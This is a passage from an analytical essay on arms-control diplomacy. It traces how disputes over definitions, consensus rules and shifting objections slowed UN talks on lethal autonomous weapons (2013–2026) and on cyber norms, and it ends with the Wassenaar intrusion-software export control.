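The treaty's definitions left little to argue about, because Annex A listed eight chemicals and gave each a weight for its power to destroy ozone. CFC-12 had a weight of 1 and CFC-113, a solvent, had a weight of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of CFC-12 counted the same as 125 tonnes of CFC-113. Governments could calculate each country's consumption from production and trade records. The counts were imperfect because smugglers built up a thriving black market, but officials knew which chemicals to look for.

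The adjustment procedure depends on this kind of measurement. A majority can change a limit from 50% to zero without reopening the rest of a treaty. Governments could adjust limits on AI the same way, but only if they first agreed on something equally countable to limit.

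## Autonomous weapons talks and the dispute over definitions

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014 without an agreed description of the weapons, and adopted one only in September 2026. The ozone treaty, by contrast, listed eight chemicals in an annex. Governments that did not want a treaty on autonomous weapons could exploit the lack of an agreed description by arguing that the weapons did not exist yet, or by proposing a definition so narrow that it excluded every weapon in service.

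### Five mandates without the word "negotiate"

The CCW's annual meeting started the talks in 2013 by calling for an informal meeting of experts, who met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A review conference then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, which first met in November 2017. Both the group and the meetings that renew its mandate decide by consensus, so opponents of a treaty can limit the group's work whenever a mandate runs out.

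| Agreed in | Task | Period of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions" that the technology raises | 2014–2016 |
| 2016 | "explore and agree on possible recommendations" | 2017–2021 |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | 2022–2023 |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | 2024–2026 |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | 2027–2028 |

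The talks have made some progress, since the group's task has become more concrete with each mandate, moving from considering questions to working on an instrument. None of the mandates contains the word "negotiate". Under the 2023 mandate, the group was also not to prejudge the instrument's nature, which left open whether it would be legally binding (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The word "elaborate", which Russia accepted in November 2026, had already appeared in the 2021 mandate.

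The arguments against going further changed over time. Russia stressed in 2017 that the weapons did not exist, and in 2018 that the group needed a definition first. In 2021 several governments asked for more study, as in the exchange over biased algorithms. By 2026 Russia was mainly arguing that existing law was enough, while the United States wanted more time to work out how that law applied.

### Russia's case in 2017 and 2018

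Russia told the first formal session that "the lack of working samples of such weapons systems remains the main problem". It acknowledged that governments had banned some weapons in advance. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, for example, came before such lasers were in wide use. But Russia argued that autonomous weapons were a broader and more complex class that people understood only approximately, and that restrictions could hold back civilian technology built on the same methods.

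Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* compared this statement with Russia's spending. The defence ministry had begun a plan in 2014 to develop military robots through 2025, and it had at least ten research centres studying autonomy in warfare. Kalashnikov, a Russian arms maker, was already marketing weapons that it said could aim and fire autonomously. Paul Scharre, an American analyst, found it incongruous that Russia called the weapons non-existent while its companies seemed to be racing to build them.

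This is the sixth sign of bad faith, investing in something a party calls remote. The evidence is not conclusive, because a sales brochure does not prove that a weapon works. Sam Bendett, who studies the Russian military, thought that Russian officials were themselves unsure how such systems would function. But Defense One reported that Russia had announced it would not follow any international ban, moratorium or regulation on the weapons. Its opposition to rules therefore did not depend on the lack of a working sample.

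Russia was one of the causes of delay in 2017. Several participants blamed the chair, Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gil, for spending the week on a general discussion of AI when governments had come prepared to talk about definitions.

In an April 2018 working paper, Russia blamed the group's difficulties on "speculative discussions divorced from reality", since no such weapons were operating and governments disagreed about what they were (Russia 2018, para. 2). It then listed three requirements for a working definition. The definition should describe the types of weapon and the conditions of their production, testing and use, allow for future development, and make sense to scientists, engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. The first requirement alone could postpone a definition until the weapons were in production, because nobody can describe how a weapon is tested until one has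 been tested.

Paragraph 3 limited the discussion to a general understanding of what future weapons with "advanced" AI might be. In paragraph 6, Russia opposed any definition that sorted weapons into "good" and "bad". This position would have ruled out the approach many governments now favour of banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest.

Paragraph 9 excluded existing highly autonomous military systems on the grounds that they were effective and selective enough to comply with the laws of war, and paragraph 10 excluded drones for the same reason. In paragraph 11 Russia objected to defining the weapons by their ability to identify a target and order a strike, because then "we would have to include the already available highly automated war systems". Russia was conceding that existing weapons could perform the functions most other governments had in mind, so working samples were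 lacking only if those weapons were excluded.

Together, these paragraphs leave nothing to regulate, because a weapon is too speculative to discuss until somebody builds it, and then paragraph 9 exempts it as an existing system. Russia may have meant to exempt only the weapons that armies already had in 2018, as governments often do when they agree on new rules. But Russia gave no cut-off date, and paragraph 12 would have left the "forms and methods" of human control over future weapons to each state.

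### Chinese and British definitions

China took a different approach in a working paper of its own that April. It listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the whole task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
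- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

China's definition covered only weapons that had all five characteristics. No competent army would want such a weapon, and existing law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. That same month China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, but under its own definition the ban would have required it to give up almost nothing.

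In 2022 China kept the five characteristics but used them to describe "unacceptable" weapons. It added a class of "acceptable" weapons, which could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control, could be suspended at any time, and complied with the laws of war. This brought China's position closer to the approach of banning some weapons and regulating others. But a weapon that nobody could recall and that attacked only military targets would belong to neither class.

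Britain also defined autonomy narrowly. Its military doctrine, first published in 2011 and repeated in 2017, reserved the word "autonomous" for machines capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and classed others as automated. Ministers could therefore promise, without giving up any programme, that Britain would never develop fully autonomous weapons. The distinction had an honest purpose, since engineers do separate following a rule from pursuing a goal. But in 2018 a House of Lords committee found the definition inconsistent with those of other governments and asked for a new one. By 2023 Britain had no operational definition, and another Lords committee urged it to adopt one.

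The United States had used a much simpler test since 2012, when a Pentagon directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

### Testing the definitions on the Harpy

Israel Aerospace Industries has sold the Harpy since the 1990s, and China was an early customer. It is a loitering munition, a small drone with a built-in warhead that waits in the air for a target. The crew programs it to look for certain kinds of radar signal and launches it towards an area. When it detects a matching signal, it dives at the transmitter and explodes. Nobody approves the individual target, and the crew need not know in advance that a radar is there.

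| Definition | Does it cover the Harpy? | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Russian defence ministry, 2018 | No | It excludes munitions |
| The rest of Russia's 2018 paper | No | It exempts drones and existing highly automated systems |
| China, 2018, and "unacceptable" weapons, 2022 | No | The Harpy does not learn, and it attacks only radars |
| Britain, 2011 to 2018 | No | The Harpy does not understand a commander's intent |
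| United States, since 2012 | Yes | It selects and attacks a target without further human action |
| CCW draft, December 2025 | Yes | It identifies, selects and attacks a target without human intervention |
| CCW text, September 2026 | Yes, with room for argument | It is capable of choosing among radars for itself |

The Russian ministry's definition includes equipment "under remote control by an operator", so a robot that a soldier steers by radio could count as an autonomous weapon. Yet the Harpy, which chooses its own target, does not count as one.

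The word "lethal" might have given governments another way to argue that a weapon fell outside the description. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reported that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word in the 2025 talks. A government could then have claimed that the Harpy attacks equipment, not people. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), kept "lethal" but closed this loophole by stating that a weapon still counts if someone can use it just to damage objects. Another clause states that a weapon is not excluded because a human operator set its target parameters, which addresses the argument that a person has already chosen the target by programming in a type of radar.

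In September 2026 the group refined the description. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the change shortly before the text was due for adoption, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript produced by speech recognition software. The description covers a weapon if the people planning the attack name only a class of targets and the weapon selects which members of that class to attack. It does not cover a weapon if the planners have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as a particular enemy formation.

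A crew that sends a Harpy to find any air defence radar in a valley is therefore using an autonomous weapon. If the crew has located one battery and sends the Harpy to destroy its radars, the exclusion seems to apply. Yet the chair also stated that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. A Harpy aimed at a known battery can still find targets on its own. A government that wanted to exempt its loitering munitions could try to exploit this ambiguity.

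The description governments finally accepted is close to the one the Pentagon published in 2012, two years before the talks began. So the lack of a definition was not mainly a technical problem, although the details about target groups took work. China and Russia joined a consensus on a description much broader than the ones they had proposed in 2018, which is evidence that at least some of their positions were open to bargaining.

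### The last days of the September session

Support for a treaty had been growing. During the group's March 2026 session, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, the women's league that also published Acheson's account. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the 128 CCW parties, just over half, among these states.

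On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair, In den Bosch, circulated a revised text. He had already made one large concession by removing a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. The December draft had said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing" or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

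Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss but could accept the text. Canada, France and South Korea were ready to accept it as it stood. Switzerland called it a minimum and warned against weakening it further. Russia welcomed "another step in the right direction" but wanted more fine-tuning. The American delegate described the main remaining work as a "technical exercise" of stating the law correctly, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript.

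The Washington Post reported on 26 September that American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text in the final 15 hours and removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner (summarised in Yu, 2026, *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*). The newspaper cited three people familiar with the talks and documents it had seen. The diplomats also got a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI removed, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

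Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Chinese state news agency account of the Post's report, adds that the American and Russian governments deleted a reference to ethical considerations. UN cameras were off and civil society observers had left the room. Their delegations had about ten lawyers each, almost twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. As in the climate talks, an equal right to object was less useful to delegations without enough staff to read the amendments.

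The Post's sources were anonymous, but public statements support the general account. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on human control. France said other points were missing and needed more discussion, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, both of which the December draft had covered. These remarks come from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting.

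The wording on predictability had already disappeared from the draft early in the year, when, *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will noted, some participants complained that previously agreed language was missing. The December text still prohibited the use of weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires, which protects civilians in much the same way. But "reliable" adds a further requirement, because a weapon that predictably hits the wrong vehicle one time in ten is still unreliable.

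The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. It still contained the description of the weapons, some prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on accountability. In den Bosch called this "a monumental result".

The American deletions are hard to explain because the Pentagon's own directive, revised by the Biden administration in 2023, contained provisions similar to several of them. According to Tan, these included the use of human judgement in checking autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The United States should have had little difficulty accepting internationally what its forces already had to do at home, so the refusal fits the fourth sign of bad faith. A possible innocent explanation is that American diplomats did not want to commit themselves abroad to a policy their government was rewriting. In June 2026 President Trump had ordered a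 revision of the directive within 90 days, and the Pentagon had not published a new version by late September. A president can also change a directive at will, whereas other countries might cite an agreed UN text against the United States for decades.

### Positions at the November conference

The review conference in November had to decide what the experts would do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted governments to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. An Irish-led proposal set aside 25 days for negotiation in 2027, nearly as many as the 30 days the experts had formally met over the previous three years.

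Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), again citing the Guardian, reports that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed setting a timetable for a binding agreement, and that Britain did not join the 50 states. Judging by government statements at the September preparatory meeting, they had different reasons.

- Russia wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions" and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.
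- The United States asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply the law.
- Britain wanted a new mandate that could command broad support and did not ask for negotiations.
- India wanted enough time to continue deliberating, and warned against stigmatising new technologies.
- China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", without specifying one.
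- France favoured negotiations but was ready to accept less.

Turkey had gone further on the last day of the expert session, saying that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. So although Russia did most of the visible blocking in November, a treaty would have met resistance from several other military powers.

Løvold reports that Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the opening Monday. By Thursday, one proposed alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", which would have repeated the expiring mandate. Delegates had also qualified the purpose of the new agreement so that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". On Friday afternoon the text included the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, as the CCW is itself a framework to which governments attach protocols. Supporters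 of a treaty then made further concessions, first accepting an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", meaning that it would probably be binding, and then dropping the presumption as well.

Russia's objections on the last night then reduced the task to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, a legal news service, the experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. That decision also needs consensus, so either Russia or the United States can still block a binding treaty after the experts have written one. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome "a significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Jurist also reports that Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or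 were open to negotiating one.

The word "elaborate" in the mandate may matter less than it first seemed, because experts who spend two years drafting an instrument line by line are negotiating, whatever the mandate calls it. The majority did lose a commitment to a binding result and a deadline for one, both of which would have made further delay more embarrassing.

### The resisting states' best arguments

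Governments that oppose a treaty have three serious arguments, and none depends on the weapons being imaginary.

Autonomy can make attacks more precise, and Russia argued in its 2018 paper that better guidance reduces the risk of hitting civilians by accident. Suppose an artillery unit needs 20 unguided shells to destroy a radar near a village, but only one munition that homes in on the radar's signal. Banning the munition would mean 19 more explosions near the village. Supporters of a treaty can accept this but still object that the munition may strike a transmitter its crew did not know about, perhaps on a hospital roof. The precision argument is strong against a ban on all autonomous weapons but much weaker against the December draft, which prohibited weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and left the others legal with conditions.

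The second argument is that the law already covers these weapons. Attackers must distinguish between soldiers and civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and take precautions, whatever technology they use. Many states must also review new weapons before adopting them. A badly written treaty could narrow these obligations by implying that anything it does not mention is allowed.

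The law requires people to make these judgements but leaves unsettled how long before an attack they may make them. A commander who launches a munition that circles for six hours judges the situation at launch, but a school bus may arrive in the fifth hour. The dispute in Geneva is partly about whether existing law forbids such a launch or governments need to write a new rule.

If existing law is enough, states should have little reason to object to writing it down, but Turkey gave a reason why they might. Neither Turkey nor the United States is a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains much of this law. Turkey feared that if it accepted sentences containing "must", other governments could later claim that the rules bound every state as custom. This is a legitimate legal concern, and it helps to explain why the American delegation brought so many lawyers. It does not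 explain the removal of the words "predictable" and "reliable", unless the United States thought that they went beyond current law.

Third, human control is difficult to define. Russia doubted in 2018 that anyone could develop criteria for when control was "significant". In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), which also draws on the Post. One team checking those targets in sequence would have had about 86 seconds for each. A system that only proposes targets for people to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the CCW description. Yet a crew that studies a valley for a day before launching a Harpy may exercise more judgement than an officer who approves a target every minute and a half.

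A requirement for human review can also contradict the definition of an autonomous weapon. If a person has to check every target just before the strike, the weapon no longer engages targets without human intervention, and the rule amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons. A government that wanted to regulate them could have objected to such a clause in good faith. It would have had less reason to object to the December wording, which required a person to assess the legal effects of how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, but not necessarily to check each target just before the strike.

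The December draft also answered much of Russia's doubt about criteria. Under it, states would have to limit a weapon's autonomous attacks by target type, duration, area and number, which avoided the need to measure how significant control was. A Harpy, for example, could be limited to one strike on a military radar, in one valley, within two hours. An investigator could later compare those limits with the mission plan, but checking them in advance would be harder because they are mostly software settings.

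### From "no such weapons" to "existing law is enough"

Russia changed its main argument while the weapons were becoming harder to dismiss. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that Kargu-2 drones, made by the Turkish company STM, had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020 and that their programming let them attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their targets in that mode, and the company's head said that an operator had to approve any attack. By November 2026, ABC News reported, activists were saying that armed drones that could strike targets independently were already in service in some conflict zones, though not yet widely.

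At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia stated that international law was "fully applicable" to weapons that use AI, and that "already at this stage" it could see big advantages in autonomous ones. It no longer spoke of a lack of sample weapons. It also said that its position on regulation was unchanged, which was largely true. In 2018 it had written that the forms and methods of human control should remain at the discretion of states, and in 2026 its delegate said in nearly the same words that states should decide them.

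So Russia's conclusion stayed the same while its main reason changed, which is the second sign of bad faith. The evidence is weaker than if Russia had invented a new objection after losing an argument, because it had already claimed in 2018 that its existing systems complied with the laws of war. A government can honestly believe that a rule is both premature and unnecessary, and it will naturally drop the first argument when it goes out of date. But the change shows that the lack of working samples was never the main obstacle, although Russia had called it "the main problem". Governments that spent 2017 and 2018 trying to answer that objection could not have won Russia's agreement by doing so.

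Russia also showed the third sign, applying different standards to benefits and harms. In 2018 it treated the risks of future weapons as speculative, yet said the purpose of the talks was to explore how to use these weapons "in a most adequate manner". In 2026 it was confident about the weapons' advantages but unconvinced by the arguments for restricting them, and it named no evidence that would convince it.

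Russia's conduct towards outside experts is harder to excuse. Its 2018 paper called for the group to work in an "utmost open manner" with as many experts as possible. Varella (2024) recorded in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting only with restrictions on observers, so governments had to meet informally. Varella writes for a disarmament campaign that had a stake in the dispute, and a military power may have honest reasons to keep activists out of some meetings. But one would expect a government that complains of an "approximate" understanding of a technology to want more people who study it at the meetings.

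There is little evidence of what Russian officials privately believe about the danger. They may think the weapons are manageable and that Russia needs them. In Ukraine both armies jam the radio links between drones and their operators, which makes a drone that can finish an attack by itself much more valuable. If officials do think this, the cost of acting in the earlier inequality is high for Russia, and it has a rational reason to refuse. Further study of definitions would then not change its vote.

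The United States, by contrast, has not claimed that the weapons do not exist. It defined them in 2012, and the subgroups and exchanges of practice it has requested would help governments learn something. But its resistance to binding rules has hardened. It voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, objecting that the second could lead towards global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Because this is open opposition to a rule, other governments can at least answer it directly.

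Other states can use the new mandate to test the American request for more time. The United States said the experts had needed longer on two subjects: how existing law applies to the use of these weapons, and when states should review modified ones. If the experts settle both by 2028 and the United States still wants more time, its partners will have good reason to doubt that a lack of time was the obstacle.

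## Cyber rules and the argument that it is too early

In 2017 Russia argued against regulating autonomous weapons on the grounds that no working samples existed. In 1998 it had asked for international rules on another technology whose dangers were still mostly hypothetical, and the United States had answered that it was too early. *Letter dated 23 September 1998* (Lavrov, 1998) contains a proposal to the UN from Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, on "information weapons", meaning ways of damaging another country's information systems. Ivanov conceded that the threat was perhaps still "only potential", but he wanted preventive measures at once because the effects of such weapons might one day compare with those of weapons of mass destruction. His draft resolution asked governments to define the weapons and to consider treaties prohibiting the most dangerous kinds.

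That December the General Assembly adopted a milder resolution without a vote. The text, which the United Nations (1999) published in January, asked governments about basic definitions and "international principles", but no longer about prohibitions. The Secretary-General collected their replies in a report the following August.

### Why the United States answered "premature"

Tikk and Kerttunen (2018), in *Parabasis*, a history of the talks, quote the American reply in that report. The United States considered it "premature to formulate overarching principles" covering every aspect of information security. Tikk-Ringas (2012), in *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunication*, sets out the reasons:

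- Information security was a much larger subject than the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, could cover. It also involved trade, intellectual property, law enforcement, counter-terrorism and global communications.
- Governments were not the only proper focus, because individuals, companies and associations had important concerns of their own.
- Criminal misuse of the technology threatened every state, so the military side was not the obvious place to start.
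- Governments needed to do a good deal of "systematic thinking" before going further.

None of these reasons is a capability forecast. The United States did not claim that cyber weapons were impossible or far off, and it would have struggled to, since its own armed forces published a joint doctrine for information operations in October 1998. In *Cyber arms control and resilience*, Tikk attributes the Russian initiative partly to wariness of American doctrine.

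Richard Clarke, a senior security official in the Clinton White House, admitted in a 2010 book that he had rejected the Russian proposal himself (Maurer, 2011). He wrote that he had considered the proposal largely propaganda and verification impossible, and that the United States had not yet worked out what it wanted to do in cyber war. That last reason, which is missing from Tikk-Ringas's account of the official replies, suggests that principles were premature partly because American officials did not yet know whether a ban would help or hurt them.

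Other governments could see that self-interest was involved. In August 1999 more than 60 people from over 40 countries met privately in Geneva, and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) summarised the discussion in *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (1999). A few major powers had built offensive capabilities, wanted to remain free to use them and objected to limits, while states that felt vulnerable wanted limits. But the summary also partly supported the sceptics. It said existing approaches to arms control were unlikely to limit what states developed, and noted separately that attackers were hard to identify and that victims would struggle to tell a state from a vandal.

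American officials opposed new international law on cyber operations between 2004 and 2020, but their reasons changed. In 2004 they called a convention on military uses of information technology "completely unnecessary" because the law of armed conflict already governed them. In 2010, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Maurer cites, they considered a treaty premature because Russia and China could get round it by using third parties. In 2020 they said it was premature to develop new law until states had explained how they thought existing law applied. Russia's argument against new rules on autonomous weapons changed in a similar way. It first cited the lack of samples of such weapons, and later said that existing law was sufficient.

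A changing objection is one sign of bad faith, and there is a little more evidence of bad faith here. The United States complained that governments lacked a common understanding of the subject, yet by Tikk-Ringas's account it avoided defining the main terms. But it also proposed discussing the subject in other forums, including the G8 and regional bodies in Asia and the Americas, and it sent an expert to every UN group. Its doubts about verification were also sound. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state can copy attack software in seconds and store it anywhere. The American position looks most like a real objection to the proposed treaty that also happened to protect a military lead.

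### "Information security" and "cybersecurity"

Russia and the United States also disagreed about what the talks should cover. Russia's term, "information security", covered networks and the information on them. Russia's 1999 submission included "individual and social consciousness" among the things to protect, and listed mass manipulation of a country's population as one way to use information as a weapon. The United States and its allies wanted to discuss only the security of networks and infrastructure, for which "cybersecurity" became the usual word.

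Suppose one government releases a computer worm that shuts down a neighbour's power stations, while another funds a news site that reports on protests in the neighbour's capital. The worm is an attack under both the Russian and American definitions. The news site is a possible weapon under the Russian definition but has nothing to do with security under the American one.

Western governments feared that a treaty based on the Russian definition would legitimise censorship. The United States warned that it would imply that governments had a right to ban information from abroad that they considered politically, socially or culturally disruptive. Britain refused to recognise "information security" in the Russian sense, since governments could cite it to justify controls on speech beyond what human rights law allows. These fears were reasonable, because the Russian government had tried to censor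 the press directly in the 1990s.

Russia feared that the narrower definition would prohibit the attacks it might make while permitting the ones it worried about most. Tikk and Kerttunen write that Russia wanted to keep the control over information that it had struggled to maintain during the wars in Chechnya. They also report a Russian claim that its terms came from American military doctrine, which dealt with psychological operations as well as attacks on computers. Maurer quotes Ronald Deibert, a Canadian political scientist, who thought that Russia worried more about protest movements organising online than about protecting the internet. China shared Russia's view. Some developing countries also wanted strong national control, in their case because most of the technology they used was foreign. Cuba complained that the United States could impose technical standards that made aggression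 easier.

No study of networks could have settled this, because the two sides disagreed about what people should be free to say. But their definitions overlapped, and governments could have started with the worm and left out the news site. Brazil proposed dividing the subject differently, asking the committee to deal with cyber warfare separately from crime and terrorism. The agreements governments later reached mostly fall within the overlap between the two sides' definitions.

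### What stopped each group

Russia proposed a group of governmental experts in 2001, and the first one met in 2004. All the groups worked by consensus.

| Period | Members | Result | Main obstacle to going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | 15 states | No report | Definition, and interest in a treaty or in avoiding one |
| 2009–2010 | 15 states | Agreed that the threats were serious | Interest |
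| 2012–2013 | 15 states | Agreed that existing international law applies | Interest |
| 2014–2015 | 20 states | Eleven voluntary norms | Interest, argued as law |
| 2016–2017 | 25 states | No report | Interest, argued as law |
| 2019–2021 | 25 states | Report on norms and law | Interest, argued as law |
| 2019–2021 | All UN members | Report endorsing earlier work | Interest in a treaty or in avoiding one |
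| 2021–2025 | All UN members | Agreed to set up a permanent mechanism | Interest in a treaty or in avoiding one |

The first group failed mainly because its members disagreed over definitions. Its Russian chairman, Andrey Krutskikh, said that "even with the use of translation" the members spoke different languages on the essential issues. They could not agree on whether to discuss the content of information, and the United States and European countries rejected any reference to disarmament. But A. A. Streltsov, a member of the Russian delegation, said the main cause was disagreement over whether existing law was enough to regulate hostile use. Maurer notes that the failure was unusual because the UN seldom starts such an exercise unless it expects at least a minimal agreement.

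From 2005 to 2008 the United States was the only country to vote against Russia's annual resolution. Its opposition did little to isolate Russia, which opened the text to co-sponsors and attracted 30. Maurer and Healey (2016) date the change in American policy to the Obama administration, which began to promote international norms. In 2010 the United States co-sponsored the resolution for the first time. By then Russia had given up the parts that looked most like first steps towards an arms control treaty. It had dropped the request for definitions from governments and replaced "international principles" with "international concepts" and "possible measures".

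Meanwhile, cyber attacks had made it hard to call the threat hypothetical. Attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic in 2007, and other cyber attacks accompanied the war in Georgia in 2008. The second group agreed in 2010 that threats to information security were among the most serious challenges of the century. This is the one point at which better evidence of the danger clearly helped, though it brought agreement only on the problem and not on a treaty. Officials in Estonia and Georgia suspected that Russia, which was asking for a ban on such attacks, had been involved in them. Also in 2010, researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel.

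In 2013 Russia conceded that existing international law applied to states' use of the technology, and the United States and its partners accepted that "additional norms could be developed over time". Each side could claim this wording supported its position. Two years later the fourth group agreed on eleven voluntary norms. For example, states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack its emergency response teams, and they should help fix vulnerabilities. Tikk and Kerttunen explain that the experts put norms and law in separate sections so that nobody could treat a disagreement about existing law as proof that the world needed a treaty.

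### The collapse in 2017

The fifth group had to say how the law applies but could not agree. Western experts wanted the report to confirm that a state may defend itself against a cyber attack serious enough to count as an armed attack, and that the laws of war protect civilians from cyber operations during a conflict. China argued that mentioning either rule would legitimise cyber conflict, and Cuba objected on similar grounds. Michele Markoff, the American expert, publicly concluded that governments unwilling to affirm these rules believed they could act without limits.

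Her inference was too quick. The Western reading is better law, because a rule on how to fight does not authorise anyone to start. Yet Tikk and Kerttunen, who advised the Estonian and Finnish experts, point out that the states pressing this reading had operational interests in it. They had invested in cyber operations, and a clear rule that intruding on foreign networks violates sovereignty would have hindered espionage and attacks short of war. In 2018 Britain said that sovereignty was a principle of international law but not a rule that cyber operations could break.

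China's later conduct also counts against Markoff's reading. In May 2021 the sixth group, which included China, Russia and the United States, noted that the laws of war apply to cyber operations in armed conflict. It added that recalling the principles of those laws does not legitimise or encourage conflict. China accepted this clause, which answered the 2017 objection. If China had raised the objection only to prevent agreement, it would have had little reason to accept the clause.

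### From two rival groups to a permanent one

After the collapse, Russia and the United States each proposed a resolution on how to continue. Defense One's *Russia, US Offer Competing Vision of Cyber Norms to the UN* (2018) described a clash that set Russia, China and their largely autocratic partners against a group of democracies led by the United States. The General Assembly adopted both resolutions, which created another group of 25 experts and a working group open to all members.

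Russia's comments on the open group's first draft show that it had not fully accepted the earlier bargain. Russian Federation (2020) acknowledged that consensus on a universal legal basis was not possible for the moment, and asked the group to concentrate on norms. But it complained that the draft "insistently promotes" the eleven norms of 2015, which a Russian expert had helped write, and preferred the list in Russia's own 2018 resolution. A majority had voted for that list, but the 2015 norms had the consensus of a group that included all the major cyber powers.

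The open group reached consensus in March 2021. World Politics Review's *A Breakthrough for Global Cyber Governance* described the progress in the text as fairly limited, but called it remarkable that all 193 members had agreed in a process that began as a contested Russian proposal. That December, as Romashkina records, the General Assembly adopted a joint Russian-American resolution by consensus, and the two tracks merged.

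The second open group began work that same month and continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It set up a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident, a small measure that works whatever anyone believes about future attacks. In July 2025 it agreed by consensus to replace itself with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which began with an organisational session in March 2026. The Global Mechanism holds regular plenary sessions and has two thematic groups, one on specific challenges and one on helping poorer countries build their defences. Governments no longer need to renew a mandate every few years, so nobody can threaten to let the talks lapse. Decisions still require consensus, and governments have been arguing over a binding treaty for nearly as long as the talks have existed.

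Russia got the permanent UN forum it had long wanted, and the United States avoided the treaty. Tikk and Kerttunen argued in 2018 that the expert groups never had a real prospect of dealing with the hardest security questions. Events since then have mostly supported that view, though governments can cite the agreed norms when they accuse each other of attacks.

### A definition that caught the wrong people

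Companies and governments often exaggerate the trouble a definition will cause, but in one cyber case they were largely right. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments, 41 at the time, that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology. Each member then controls exports of the listed items under its own law. In December 2013 the members added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the lists. European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents, and the members wanted to require a licence for such sales.

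The new definition covered software that was designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. To count as intrusion software, it also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the device would run outside instructions. The members controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge ("technology") needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

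Commercial spyware met both conditions, but so did much of what defenders write. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router. To prove the flaw is real, she writes a program that gets past the router's protections and makes it run her commands. The program is intrusion software, and her notes on how it works are technology for developing it. Sending them to the manufacturer would be an export that might need a licence, and attackers could use the flaw while she waited. Wassenaar's general exemption for information in the public domain made this worse, because she could publish the notes for everyone, including criminals, without a licence, but might need one to send them privately to the only company able to fix the router.

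The problem became urgent in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the control. Its draft was stricter than it had to be. The department would by default refuse licences for products that included or supported previously unknown exploits. It received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google wrote that it might need tens of thousands of licences. The department withdrew the draft for revision, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate the text of the control. It took security researchers to the talks as technical advisers.

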